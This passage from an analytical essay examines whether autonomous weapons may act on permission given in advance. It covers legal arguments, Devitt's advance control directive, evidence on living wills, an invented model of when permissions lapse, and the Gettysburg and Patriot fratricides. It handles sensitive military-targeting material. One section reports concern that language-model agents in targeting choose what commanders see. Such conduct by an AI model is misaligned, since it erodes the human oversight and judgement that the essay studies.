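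Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the longer it has been since a person last set a weapon's limits, the greater the risk of results the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Their example is a weapon programmed from observations of daily life in the target area. People's routines change, and the weapon may attack based on outdated observations. Signals hardly reach underwater, so the last chance to revise an underwater weapon's limits is probably at launch.

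This concession brings Schmitt and Thurnher closer to Lieblich than their conclusions suggest. Both sides accept that a judgement becomes outdated, but Schmitt and Thurnher think this happens gradually. I think they are right, though the number of hours passed is a poor measure of how outdated a judgement is. A judgement about an empty stretch of ocean may hold for days, while one about a market street may not hold for ten minutes. Any permission therefore needs to state when it stops being valid. Devitt's advance control directive, a signed document for systems out of contact, would have to include this.

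### Training a weapon like a soldier

Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, observes that armies already field autonomous weapons, namely soldiers. No commander can be sure how a soldier will act in combat. The law accepts this because training, discipline and responsible command give enough confidence that soldiers will act lawfully. Corn argues that an autonomous weapon should be acceptable if it gives the same kind of confidence, and that armed forces must secure that confidence before they field the weapon.

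In Corn's scheme, that requires three things. The command that wants the weapon has to define its task and purpose precisely, so that lawyers know what they are reviewing. The state has to set standards of compliance that the weapon must meet. And the legal review that Article 36 of the Protocol requires for new weapons has to become far more thorough, with reviewers who understand the software. Corn would hold the weapon to a higher standard than a new soldier, partly because engineers can test software in ways that no one can test a person. He mentions Robert Bales, the American staff sergeant who murdered sixteen Afghan villagers in 2012, as an example of a defect discovered too late. The other reason is that the commander in the field has almost no chance to correct the weapon later.

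He supports the approach by comparing two weapons, neither of which can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, because anybody may step on one. The Phalanx gun on American warships has caused no comparable outcry, because little except an attacking missile approaches a ship at sea low and fast. For the Phalanx, it was enough that people had decided beforehand where and against what it would operate.

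Corn's reply is strong if the law's concern is how often attackers hit the wrong people, but weaker against the claim that somebody must consider each case. A soldier trained for checkpoint duty still has to look at the car and decide what to do. Corn also admits that a field commander must essentially "take on faith" the weapon's capacity to judge. He compares the weapon to a replacement soldier fresh from basic training, then says that even this comparison is too generous to the weapon, because a recruit begins to absorb the unit's standards on arrival. He proposes moving some criminal responsibility from the field commander to the officials who bought and approved the weapon. That may be fair to the commander, but it leaves the decisive judgement to the people furthest in time from the attack.

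### What an order is for

*The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon* (Bassok, 2020) disputes the third premise instead, arguing that Lieblich and Benvenisti have misunderstood orders. In Joseph Raz's account, an order is an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A soldier told to hold a bridge until dusk is not supposed to weigh whether the bridge is worth holding. If every soldier reopened the question, the order would be pointless. The law reflects this, since a soldier who commits a crime under orders may have a defence even if the order would not have survived a court's scrutiny under administrative law. The exception is an order so plainly criminal that any soldier must refuse it. So soldiers do not have a duty of constant discretion, and a machine need not differ from them in this respect if it lacks discretion.

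This point is stronger for soldiers than for commanders. The defence of superior orders excuses the subordinate, but it does not show that the superior had no duty to keep the attack under review, and the superior can still recall a patrol that has a radio. An order also replaces only some of a soldier's reasons for acting. The order about the bridge settles whether to hold it, but probably not what to do when a school bus drives on to it. A soldier can see that the order was not meant for this situation and can ask or wait.

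Bassok argues that soldiers differ from machines in emotion rather than reason. Military lawyers now approve many orders in advance, and if legal scrutiny were all that mattered, a soldier carrying out an approved order would add nothing that a machine lacks. But soldiers sometimes recoil from what they see, even when a lawyer has cleared it. Bassok's earlier chapter, *Missing in Action* (2016), argued that lawyers' approval, combined with the loss of the soldier's direct view of the battlefield, makes forces more likely to carry out some manifestly unlawful orders. Both conditions are present when a machine is given permission in advance, because lawyers have cleared the rules and no one is looking when the weapon fires. Bassok thus weakens Lieblich's argument but supplies a different reason for the same worry.

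### Time to think and facts to think about

Lieblich concludes that people should make the final decision, and the philosopher Peter Asaro has set conditions for that decision to be legitimate. The person who verifies the target and starts the attack must have enough time to deliberate, be suitably trained and well informed, and be accountable for the result. Asaro wants a human to make a considered decision in this way about the lives at stake in every use of force. An untrained person who presses a button to approve targets as they scroll down a screen would be a human in the loop but would not meet these conditions.

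The ship's captain at noon does well on the conditions of time, training and accountability, but badly on information. The sailor at the console two hours later has the information but only about a minute to use it.

Commanders on land face a similar problem when software recommends targets. A 2026 article on The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, describes an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for recommendations from a system they did not build or review and cannot fully audit. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says that such systems turn judgements that depend on context into numerical thresholds and predictions, which steers commanders towards the machine's choice. A person who approves a recommendation because its score of 0.93 is above 0.9 has limited their discretion about as much as an engineer who wrote that threshold into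 the software a year before.

Asaro would respond that designing systems that put people in this position is irresponsible. That criticism is fair for a targeting program whose owners chose its pace, but not for the ship's crew, because the attacker determined the missile's speed. When people have no time to deliberate once they know the facts, a decision they made earlier may be better, because they could think it through more carefully even though they had less information.

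### The freedom not to shoot

All the replies so far assume that the aim is to apply the law correctly. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept that a machine might do this as well as people or better, but they still object. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets under certain conditions but never obliges them to. A person carrying out an attack can decide not to go through with it, and a machine that fires whenever its conditions are met removes that choice.

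Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the parapet in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, although it would have been lawful. He admitted that he was a poor shot, but said he held fire partly because of the trousers, since a man in that state was visibly a fellow creature.

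Shany and Shereshevsky draw two conclusions, one about dignity and the other about how much force is used in war. For their dignity, people need to feel that their lives are not scripted, and as long as a human holds the weapon, both the attacker and the target can believe that things might still turn out differently. Armies also do not attack every target they lawfully could, and a force of machines might come much closer to doing so.

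They accept that the argument could be outweighed if a machine greatly reduced suffering. They find no explicit rule in the law of armed conflict that requires human control at the moment of attack, so they derive one from general principles of humanity and from human rights law. They acknowledge that states may not comply with an obligation derived this way.

Programmers can instruct a machine to fire only at people who are themselves firing, or never to fire at anyone running away. Schmitt and Thurnher thought this was one advantage of such weapons, because a machine has no life to protect and can be made to wait until someone shoots at it. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine that held back where the law allows force would weaken their case, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. Such an instruction almost entirely removes the worry about the amount of force.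 If a weapon attacks everything it lawfully may, somebody wrote its permission too broadly and could have written it more narrowly.

The point about choice holds up better. As they note, restraint in a program is itself scripted. Orwell could hardly have written a rule beforehand about sparing a man who was holding up his trousers, and any list of merciful exceptions would omit the cases nobody had thought of yet. Adding chance seems to restore nothing of what Orwell did, even though a machine that spared one lawful target in ten at random would give the target some reason to hope and leave the outcome open. The value of Orwell's restraint must have been that he noticed something about this man and let it affect his decision, which is very close to the individual consideration that Lieblich demands.

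Many soldiers also have only limited freedom to hold their fire. The law of armed conflict did not oblige Orwell to fire, but an officer standing next to him might have ordered him to, and armies punish disobedience. A gunner shelling a map reference ten miles away never sees his target, as Orwell saw the man holding up his trousers. The argument is strongest for weapons that replace a soldier who would have seen the person he was firing at. It has no force for the warship's battery, because the missiles it shoots down have no one aboard.

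### Machines that consider the case

Lieblich limited his conclusion to machines without discretion. He associated discretion with metacognition, the ability to examine one's own thinking. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise did not expect machines to make the law's subjective judgements in the foreseeable future. Large language models have made the premise that machines lack discretion much less secure. They can respond to facts that nobody listed in advance, write out their reasoning, notice a mistake in it and change course. A model watching the harbour through a camera might well recognise what a raised net means and so, in Lord Reid's terms, might be able to listen to something new.

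Armed forces are already integrating agents built on language models into work close to targeting, and increasingly so, according to Davidovic (2026) in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*. This work includes intelligence analysis, merging data from different sources, and battlefield management. BABL AI's summary of the paper, which has the same title, describes her concern that an agent may determine which data to show, which sensors to trust and how to turn a commander's intention into action. The person who approves the resulting plan then relies on the machine's account of the situation, after the system has already made the most important choices. Davidovic calls this a relocation of normative and epistemic authority, meaning authority over what ought to happen and over what is true.

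Her account suggests that a machine which reasons case by case avoids the objection about bound discretion but raises another about standing. The fleet gave the captain the power to decide what the battery may attack. The captain binds that power if the software applies the captain's rule, but hands it over if the software weighs each boat on its merits, and administrative law is suspicious of officials who pass on a discretion that the legislature gave them. Someone would have to show that the captain was entitled to delegate the power, and to delegate it to a machine. Lieblich's paper is not quite consistent on whether that could ever be acceptable. Its argument applies only "as long as" machines lack true discretion, but its closing lines call human beings the only agents who have it.

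Case-by-case reasoning also doesn't help the commander foresee what the system will do. Schmitt and Thurnher expected the commander to understand the values in the software and, ideally, to be able to adjust them. A language model has no such list of values to inspect, and its decisions are hard to predict because it can take new facts into account. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if an operator approves a decision by a neural network whose reasoning they cannot understand. That question is harder to answer when someone approves the system before it has reasoned about anything.

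Testing can supply part of what is missing. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) presents a benchmark that compares how closely language models follow legal targeting norms in simulated conflicts and how much harm to civilians they tolerate. It lists predictability among the operational risks. A commander who knows that one model breaks the norms half as often as another has good reason to prefer the first, and Corn would say that commanders know soldiers in much the same statistical way. But the harbour captain cannot tell from a simulated rate what the model will do this afternoon with these boats. Opinio Juris argues for assessing systems under the conditions in which forces use them, but a long mission out of contact may involve conditions that nobody has seen.

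The captain could get some of the benefit without losing all of the foresight by fixing the outer limits by rule, as before, and letting the model use its own reasoning only to hold fire within them. The system could then do nothing worse than the rule allows, and it might recognise a fisherman's net and hold fire. Even this limited discretion has a drawback, because attackers would soon learn to carry nets to avoid being fired on. Whether a machine may refuse an order altogether is a separate question.

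## What must an advance permission contain, and when does it lapse?

If nobody can reach a machine by radio to correct an incomplete order, the order has to include everything the officer might have wanted to add later, including when to stop. Devitt proposes a document for this situation, the advance control directive, modeled on the living will, or advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues not for any particular weapon but that if a state thinks an autonomous weapon is justified in a given case, someone should have to write down why, and what the weapon may do.

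### Machines that people cannot watch

People lose track of machines that are much faster or much slower than they are. An automatic cyber defence can respond to an attack before its operator realises there is one. When an uncrewed submarine crosses deep ocean at a few knots, so little happens that the person monitoring it stops paying attention. A swarm of drones may move at an ordinary speed but make too many decisions at once for a person to follow. Devitt expects people who supervise very fast or very slow machines to stop feeling in charge. Operators who can't keep up may avoid stepping in when things go badly, for fear of blame.

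She proposes that the commander think through the decisions before the mission, in a simulation that runs at human speed. The simulation slows the cyber defence down enough for the commander to work through each decision, and condenses the submarine's long voyage into a series of events that merit judgement. For a swarm, engineers can run many missions at full speed and show the commander how widely the results vary. The commander goes through the scenarios with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience, and together they set the conditions under which the machine may act. During the mission, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive.

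This method helps with speed, since a crew can replay a missile attack at a tenth of its real pace and think carefully about each step. It helps less with surprise, because the team can only rehearse situations that somebody has imagined. The harbour captain's team might simulate a thousand boats and never include the fisherman with his raised net. Devitt acknowledges this problem, citing the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's warning that no plan is reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, and the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

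### Nine things to write down

Devitt suggests nine contents for a directive and leaves the details to each state:

1. the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, such as its range, sensors and backup systems
2. the conditions it will work in, such as terrain and weather
3. the types of mission it may carry out, and their parameters
4. the legal obligations and policies that apply
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
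6. who is responsible for what, separating functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised
7. safety procedures
8. what to do about a damaged machine, including how to recover it
9. the records the machine must keep for a later review

A directive must also cover what the machine will leave undone. Devitt imagines an uncrewed naval vessel passing a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard, whom it can help only by revealing its position. If the directive does not mention rescue, the vessel will probably sail on. Devitt holds that commanders must take responsibility for inaction as well as action.

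The list has no entry for an expiry date or for cancelling the directive. An expiry date could come under the mission parameters, and Devitt does describe the directive as covering "a specified temporal period", but it should have its own entry. The commander could also write the conditions in the second entry as requirements. "The area is empty of civilian boats" may be out of date by the afternoon, so the commander could instead write "Attack only while the area is empty of civilian boats". The permission would then end as soon as the machine detects a civilian boat, provided its sensors can tell one from a military boat.

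### The person who signs

Many people contribute to a directive, but Devitt wants one commander to sign it and answer for it. She contrasts this with a law that Australia was considering for self-driving cars, under which the company behind the software would be liable for the automated driver's mistakes. Acts of war are political, she argues, and other states need to know which person decided on them. The signing commander must know the machine well. Officers higher up need only a good summary, though she suggests that they should accept ultimate responsibility for the machine's deployment.

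The signature makes the commander responsible only if the commander chose freely, knew enough and was capable of the task. An officer who was coerced or manipulated, or who simply deferred to a computer's recommendation, has not chosen freely. Devitt notes that in medicine, misleading or insufficient information undermines a patient's directive. A commander's agreement is also defective if staff present only the facts that suit their own agenda. She also worries about important decisions turning into box-ticking.

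Knowledge here means being able to picture future situations in enough detail to be responsible for them when they happen. Medical directives carry more legal weight when patients have had sustained conversations with experts rather than just one, and Devitt expects the same of commanders. Capability includes reasoning about hypothetical cases and probabilities, and knowing what will make the machine halt. For example, a ground vehicle's software might report 95 per cent confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. A commander has to know before signing that this figure may be worthless in fog, or if the enemy has set out cardboard wheels to fool the software.

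Free choice is the hardest of these conditions to meet in an armed force. An officer ordered to deploy a machine by dawn may be unable to refuse in practice, so a state that adopted such directives would need to protect officers who decline to sign. The conditions also determine only whether the signer is responsible, not whether the signer had standing to give the permission.

### Do living wills change treatment?

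Living wills have a long and discouraging record. American doctors and patients took them up in the 1970s to prevent unwanted treatment near death, such as tube feeding and resuscitation. R. Sean Morrison, a palliative care physician in New York who had researched directives for a decade, reviewed the results in a 2020 editorial, *Advance Directives/Care Planning*. He counted 80 systematic reviews covering more than 1,660 studies, which had produced only limited, low-quality evidence that directives, or the conversations meant to lead to them, change anything for patients, families or hospitals. Two American funding bodies had spent more than $300 million on such research, and about two-thirds of American adults still had no directive.

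Stronger evidence came from five randomised trials that Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) summarised in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*. Each trial compared a planning programme with usual care. The largest enrolled 12,479 residents of 360 nursing homes. The others covered 1,117 patients with cancer, 759 older people in primary care, 515 people with serious illnesses and 282 with heart failure. None found a meaningful difference in how much health care patients used, their quality of life, or whether they received the care they wanted.

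Morrison gives several reasons for the failure. Few patients know enough about their prognosis and treatments to choose well in advance. Choices made in good health don't account for fear, adaptation to disability or the wish to live until a grandchild's wedding, which influence real decisions. Many people also don't want to discuss dying. Morrison's own father refused to at 84, before a cancer operation. Reformers have tried measures such as appointing a proxy to decide for the patient, turning wishes into medical orders, storing the orders electronically and paying doctors for the conversation, but none has consistently improved the match between wishes and care. Morrison compares these efforts to repeatedly replacing the parts of a badly designed car.

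Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues, in *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, share Morrison's disappointment with the research but reject his conclusion. Results look better for people with dementia. According to *Advance directives among cognitively impaired persons who had an amyloid PET scan*, systematic reviews link planning to fewer hospital admissions for them and to care that fits their wishes more closely. Morrison accepts that directives matter for nursing home residents with advanced dementia. One plausible reason is that dementia is more predictable than many illnesses, so a directive has fewer situations to cover. Advance permission for a warship's missile defence also has fewer situations to cover.

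The trials tested whether encouraging people to plan improves their care, which is not quite the same question as whether a clear directive works when doctors follow it. Morrison, Meier and Arnold list eight steps that must all succeed. Patients must work out what they would want in imagined situations. Clinicians must draw these wishes out, and someone must record them. The record must be available when the patient can no longer decide, and still match what the patient wants. The patient's representative must choose as the patient would have, clinicians must read the document, the wishes must prevail, and the health system must pay for the care. *To bill or not to bill*, a study of German nursing homes, also raises concerns that a substantial proportion of directives there lacked meaningful content.

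A machine removes several of these obstacles. Its software contains the directive, so nobody can mislay it or forget to read it, and the machine will not override it out of deference to relatives. Machines will therefore comply more reliably than the medical evidence suggests. It is still hard to choose well about imagined situations and to make sure the choice fits when the time comes, and reliable compliance makes both difficulties more dangerous. A doctor who sees that a directive was written for some other situation can stop and ask the family, but a machine out of contact carries it out. People under pressure can behave in much the same way. Morrison, Meier and Arnold report that overwhelmed hospitals in the COVID-19 pandemic made decisions from written directives instead of talking to patients or their representatives.

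### Do people still want what they wrote?

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. Researchers questioned the patients between two and seven times. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at some point. The main influences were changes in health, mood and understanding of the prognosis. Planning conversations did not clearly make preferences more stable.

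A large Dutch study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), found contrary evidence. It followed 4,463 members of a right-to-die association and 1,263 members of a Christian patients' association, all of whom had directives, for six years. Every 18 months the researchers asked whether anything important had happened, such as an illness or a death in the family, and whether it had changed the person's views. Each time, about 97 to 98 per cent of those who had been through such an event said their preferences were the same or had become stronger.

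The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The Dutch participants had joined associations with firm views about dying, many were in reasonable health, and they judged for themselves whether they had changed. Murali and colleagues looked at seriously ill patients and counted any change, using the highest figure when a study reported several, which raises their estimate. A smaller study of frail older people, *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, found results between these two. Over 24 weeks, at least 80 per cent of participants gave stable answers about the importance of goals such as comfort and independence, but only 61 per cent did so about extending life. General values seem more stable than preferences about extending life, which matter most in an emergency.

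The most useful finding for other kinds of advance permission is that, among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed their minds was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. Murali and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, but it has a simple explanation. Two interviews several years apart miss any change that was reversed in between. If nobody checks a permission, it will look stable even when the person has changed their mind.

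### Signing for other people

A patient who signs a living will accepts a risk to their own life, whereas a commander who signs a control directive imposes risks on other people. Devitt considers part of this objection, that commanders who are in no danger themselves may take the document less seriously. She replies that they still risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused or allowed something they believe to be wrong. That is a fair answer to the worry about commitment, but it doesn't address the fisherman in the harbour, who never agreed to the risk.

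The difference affects what a directive may contain. Patients may be reckless with their own lives, and a doctor should usually respect a choice that seems foolish. Devitt's fifth entry, the commander's values and attitude to risk, gives commanders a similar freedom. This makes sense for risks to equipment. In her example, a commander may decide that pictures of an enemy position are worth losing a small drone. It makes much less sense for risks to civilians, because the law on conducting war limits how much harm an attacker may expect to cause them. Individual commanders have to judge what is proportionate, but Devitt notes that courts compare their judgement with that of a reasonable military commander, so being bold does not entitle a commander to a lower standard.

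The medical evidence about people changing their minds also has to be adapted to this case. The harbour captain's values are unlikely to change between noon and six o'clock, but the boats in the harbour will, so an order left with a machine at noon may no longer fit by six.

For patients, Morrison, Meier and Arnold recommend appointing a trusted proxy in advance and focusing on making good decisions when they are needed. The military equivalent is a supervisor with a working link to the weapon. Without that link, only the software is left to act as proxy, which again raises the question of whether the commander may delegate the decision to it.

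### Limits that keep an assumption true

Boulanin and colleagues argue that an attack is lawful only if the assumptions the commander made when activating the weapon remain valid. In their view, the attack begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anything in its area that fits its target description, even if its sensors have not yet detected it. The commander's assumptions therefore have to hold for as long as the weapon is active. Limits on target type, area, duration and surroundings help with this in different ways.

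*Target type.* Permission to attack a warship or an incoming missile does not go out of date quickly, because these objects are military by nature and remain lawful targets. A bridge is a lawful target only while destroying it offers a definite military advantage, which may end when the enemy's troops move on. Permission to attack a person can lapse at any moment, because a soldier can surrender or a civilian can stop taking part in the fighting. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think that weapons used against people are likely to need closer human involvement in all circumstances.

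*Area.* A commander can survey a small area and know what is in it, but a weapon that roams will reach places nobody has examined. Programmers can also mark schools and hospitals as off limits, but only those whose location and use they know, so they would miss a clinic that opened yesterday.

*Duration.* A time limit ends the permission before too many of the facts behind the commander's original judgement have changed, though it does not improve the judgement itself.

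Commanders can also try to keep conditions in the area from changing after they give permission. At sea and in the air, they can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft to stay out. On land, they can use fences, signs and spoken warnings. These measures depend on people noticing the warning and obeying it. Armies tried putting fences and signs around minefields, but civilians continued to die there, and those deaths contributed to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A commander who declares an exclusion zone still has a duty to judge the attack.

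Boulanin and colleagues expect that most situations will require a combination of limits, and human supervision wherever the facts might change during the attack. An enemy can jam the link that supervision depends on, so a commander who expects jamming has to set tighter limits before launch and include a fail-safe, such as an instruction to shut down or return if the weapon leaves its permitted area or exceeds its time limit.

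### An illustration: how quickly an empty area stops being empty

The numbers in this example are invented. A commander confirms that an area contains no civilians and activates a weapon there. Civilians enter at random at a constant average rate of 0.05 an hour, or one every 20 hours, and anyone who enters stays. The chance that nobody has entered after *t* hours is e^(−0.05t). The chance that the permission rests on a false assumption is therefore

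1 − e^(−0.05t)

which comes to about 5 per cent after 1 hour, 26 per cent after 6 hours and 70 per cent after 24. The chance that the weapon actually hits a civilian is lower, since it may never fire near one.

The formula can also be used to set an expiry time. To keep the chance of a false assumption below 5 per cent, the permission has to lapse after about an hour, and to keep it below 1 per cent, after 12 minutes. If an exclusion zone kept out nine in ten of the people who would otherwise enter, the rate would fall to 0.005 an hour and the permission could last about ten hours at the 5 per cent limit. Limiting the area would usually lower the rate too. Limiting the target type would not change the rate, but it would make a false assumption less dangerous, because a weapon that attacks only warships should not aim at a rowing boat.

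Suppose the permission lapses every six hours unless the commander renews it. The table gives the chance that the assumption is false while the permission is in force. In the middle column, the commander sees the whole area before renewing and ends the permission if anyone is there. In the last column, the commander renews without new information.

| Time since activation | No renewal required | Renewal after a full check | Renewal without new facts |
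|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 6 hours | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Just after 6 hours | 26% | 0% | 26% |
| Just before 12 hours | 45% | 26% | 45% |
| Just before 24 hours | 70% | 26% | 70% |

Over 24 hours, the weapon operates with a civilian present for an average of about 10 hours without renewal and about 2 hours with a full check every six hours. There is still a 70 per cent chance that somebody enters at some point in the day while the weapon is active, because checking does not keep anyone out.

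Renewing the permission without new facts achieves nothing here, because renewal does not change who is in the area. At hour six, the commander has the same information as at noon, now six hours old. How much a new check helps depends on how reliably it detects people. If the commander's camera misses one person in five, a picture showing nobody at hour six reduces the chance of a false assumption from 26 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the camera would miss everybody, the chance stays at 26 per cent, however carefully the commander studies the picture.

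Real rates vary. If fishing boats leave harbour at dawn and the rate rises to 0.5 an hour, the chance of a false assumption in one hour is 39 per cent, the same as in ten hours at the ordinary rate. A commander who knows the local routine should end the permission before dawn, even if it has been in force for only an hour.

### Expiry, renewal and revocation

A permission with an expiry time ends at that time without anyone having to act, but revoking it earlier requires someone to learn that the facts have changed and get a message through. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and an enemy who jams the signal can prolong it indefinitely.

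The important choice is whether permission continues until someone revokes it or lapses unless someone renews it. If it continues, a weapon that loses its communications link will keep attacking on old assumptions, whereas a weapon that needs renewal will stop when its permission expires. Requiring renewal is safer for civilians, but it lets an enemy disable the weapon by jamming the link for long enough. Commanders may accept that risk for a submarine hunting ships far from home. They are less likely to accept it for a ship's missile defence, though the crew can renew that permission from a console on board.

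A permission usually rests on several assumptions that go out of date at different speeds, so one timer may not be enough. Leys proposes a 72-hour timer, which is sensible for checking whether the war is still going on. A commander can confirm that with a signature, even without a view of the area. But in the illustration, the chance that a civilian had entered within 72 hours would be 97 per cent. The assumption that no civilians are present would need a much shorter timer, and a renewal would count only if someone had looked. For a soldier who might surrender at any moment, no expiry time is short enough to be useful, so the permission has to depend on someone or something able to notice that he has raised his hands.

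## How have armed forces given weapons permission in advance, and what went wrong?

Armed forces were giving weapons permission in advance long before Devitt proposed putting it all in one signed document. They mostly do this through rules of engagement. If a rule lets a ship's crew fire at any aircraft that attacks the ship, the crew doesn't need approval for each aircraft. Air defence units also work under a weapons control status, which a commander can tighten or relax as the situation changes.

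### Hold, tight and free

*Machines Under Command*, an article in The American Mind, a journal of the conservative Claremont Institute, defines the three statuses. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. A unit may therefore fire at an aircraft that nobody can identify under weapons free, but not under weapons tight.

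The article argues that this system already resolves the hardest questions about autonomous weapons. Soldiers do not ask for approval before each shot, because the commander made the controlling judgement when choosing the status. A machine hunting warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, with little civilian traffic, could operate on "tight" or "free". In the centre of Tehran, where fighters and civilians are mixed together, the same machine should be on "hold", with a person authorising each attack. The article recommends that military doctrine reserve the most permissive statuses for places where it is easy to tell targets apart. A commander who set a machine to "free" would be responsible for the results, just as they would be with a human-crewed battery.

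Deveraux (2026) similarly argues that people always control autonomous weapons, because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. But Deveraux thinks American policy has a gap on how commanders should use these weapons, and wants guidance on when officers at different levels may activate them.

But soldiers interpret the weapons status they are given. Eason (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a machine-gun crew watching over a market when several enemy fighters appear. The crew considers its rules of engagement, what the mission requires, where stray bullets might land and what the fighters are doing. Eason uses the example to argue that autonomous weapons differ only in degree from older ones, but it also shows how much a crew adds to its orders. No sensible crew would take "weapons free" as permission to shoot every shopper it had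 not identified as friendly. Someone would have to write those unstated limits into a machine's software, which would then determine what the commander's order permitted.

Even hold, the strictest status, includes a permission given in advance. The article treats hold as requiring a person to authorise each attack, but its own definition allows a unit on hold to fire in self-defence without being told to. A machine on hold would therefore need a rule for recognising an attack on itself.

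### Who decides on an Aegis ship?

On American warships with the Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and missiles, crews write advance rules called "doctrine statements". Each statement sets conditions, and the software acts automatically on any target that meets them. Engineers wrote the underlying programs, but the crew chooses the conditions to suit the ship's situation, and the captain approves them.

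How much Aegis does automatically depends on its mode. In "auto-special", it can launch missiles by itself at what it has identified as hostile, according to *Army of None*, the Arms Control Association's review of Paul Scharre's book of the same name. Scharre also describes less automatic modes, in which the software prepares an engagement but a person decides whether to fire. Activating auto-special with a particular set of statements is therefore the real-world equivalent of the order the captain gave at noon in the earlier example.

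Operators can still stop an engagement. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that Aegis and Patriot, its counterpart on land, have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. Both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. According to Scharre's book, Aegis also has a physical switch that prevents the ship's weapons from firing.

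Operators sometimes give this permission in a hurry. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes how an operator on a ship with the Phalanx gun might not switch on its algorithm until too many missiles are already on their way. The operator then has little time to ask whether the gun's settings suit the situation.

The best-known disasters involving Aegis ships resulted from human decisions. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. This happened because commanders facing aircraft and gunboats near a commercial air route were overloaded, according to Work, who suggests that better automation might have prevented it.

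In a more recent case, on 22 December 2024, after an attack by Houthi forces in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

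The captain, rather than an automatic system, decided to fire. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators found that the cruiser's equipment for telling friend from foe kept failing and that the sailors on watch did not know. Its data link with other forces was also unreliable, and people on board ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had taken no part in planning that day's mission. The investigators still held the captain responsible, calling the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". The summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command also attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning subordinates did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

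Having people decide did not protect the jets, because those people had false information about what was in the sky. Auto-special might have done no better, since a doctrine statement that relied on the same faulty identification equipment would have used the same information.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

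Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work on the Patriot system as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the Army. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American missile defence of the 1970s designed to fight a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more objects can be mistaken for a missile. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the mode's apparent success led the Army to trust it.

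On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado descended towards its base, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The system sent the aircraft an identification signal and received no reply, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder with no warning to its crew. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and launched a missile in self-defence.

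The crew had followed its rules of engagement. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command likewise reported that the crew acted within existing rules and procedures. The worst mistakes were in decisions people had made before the Tornado appeared:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have matched the known Iraqi threat. A descending Tornado met them.
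- The rules of engagement did not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that Patriot had classified as a missile.
- Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery had gone into action while its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to reach headquarters by radio through another battery.
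- Training had taught crews to fire early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

The inquiry also lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, meaning it was working without its own links to headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. The Ministry of Defence thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have helped too, since Patriot would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

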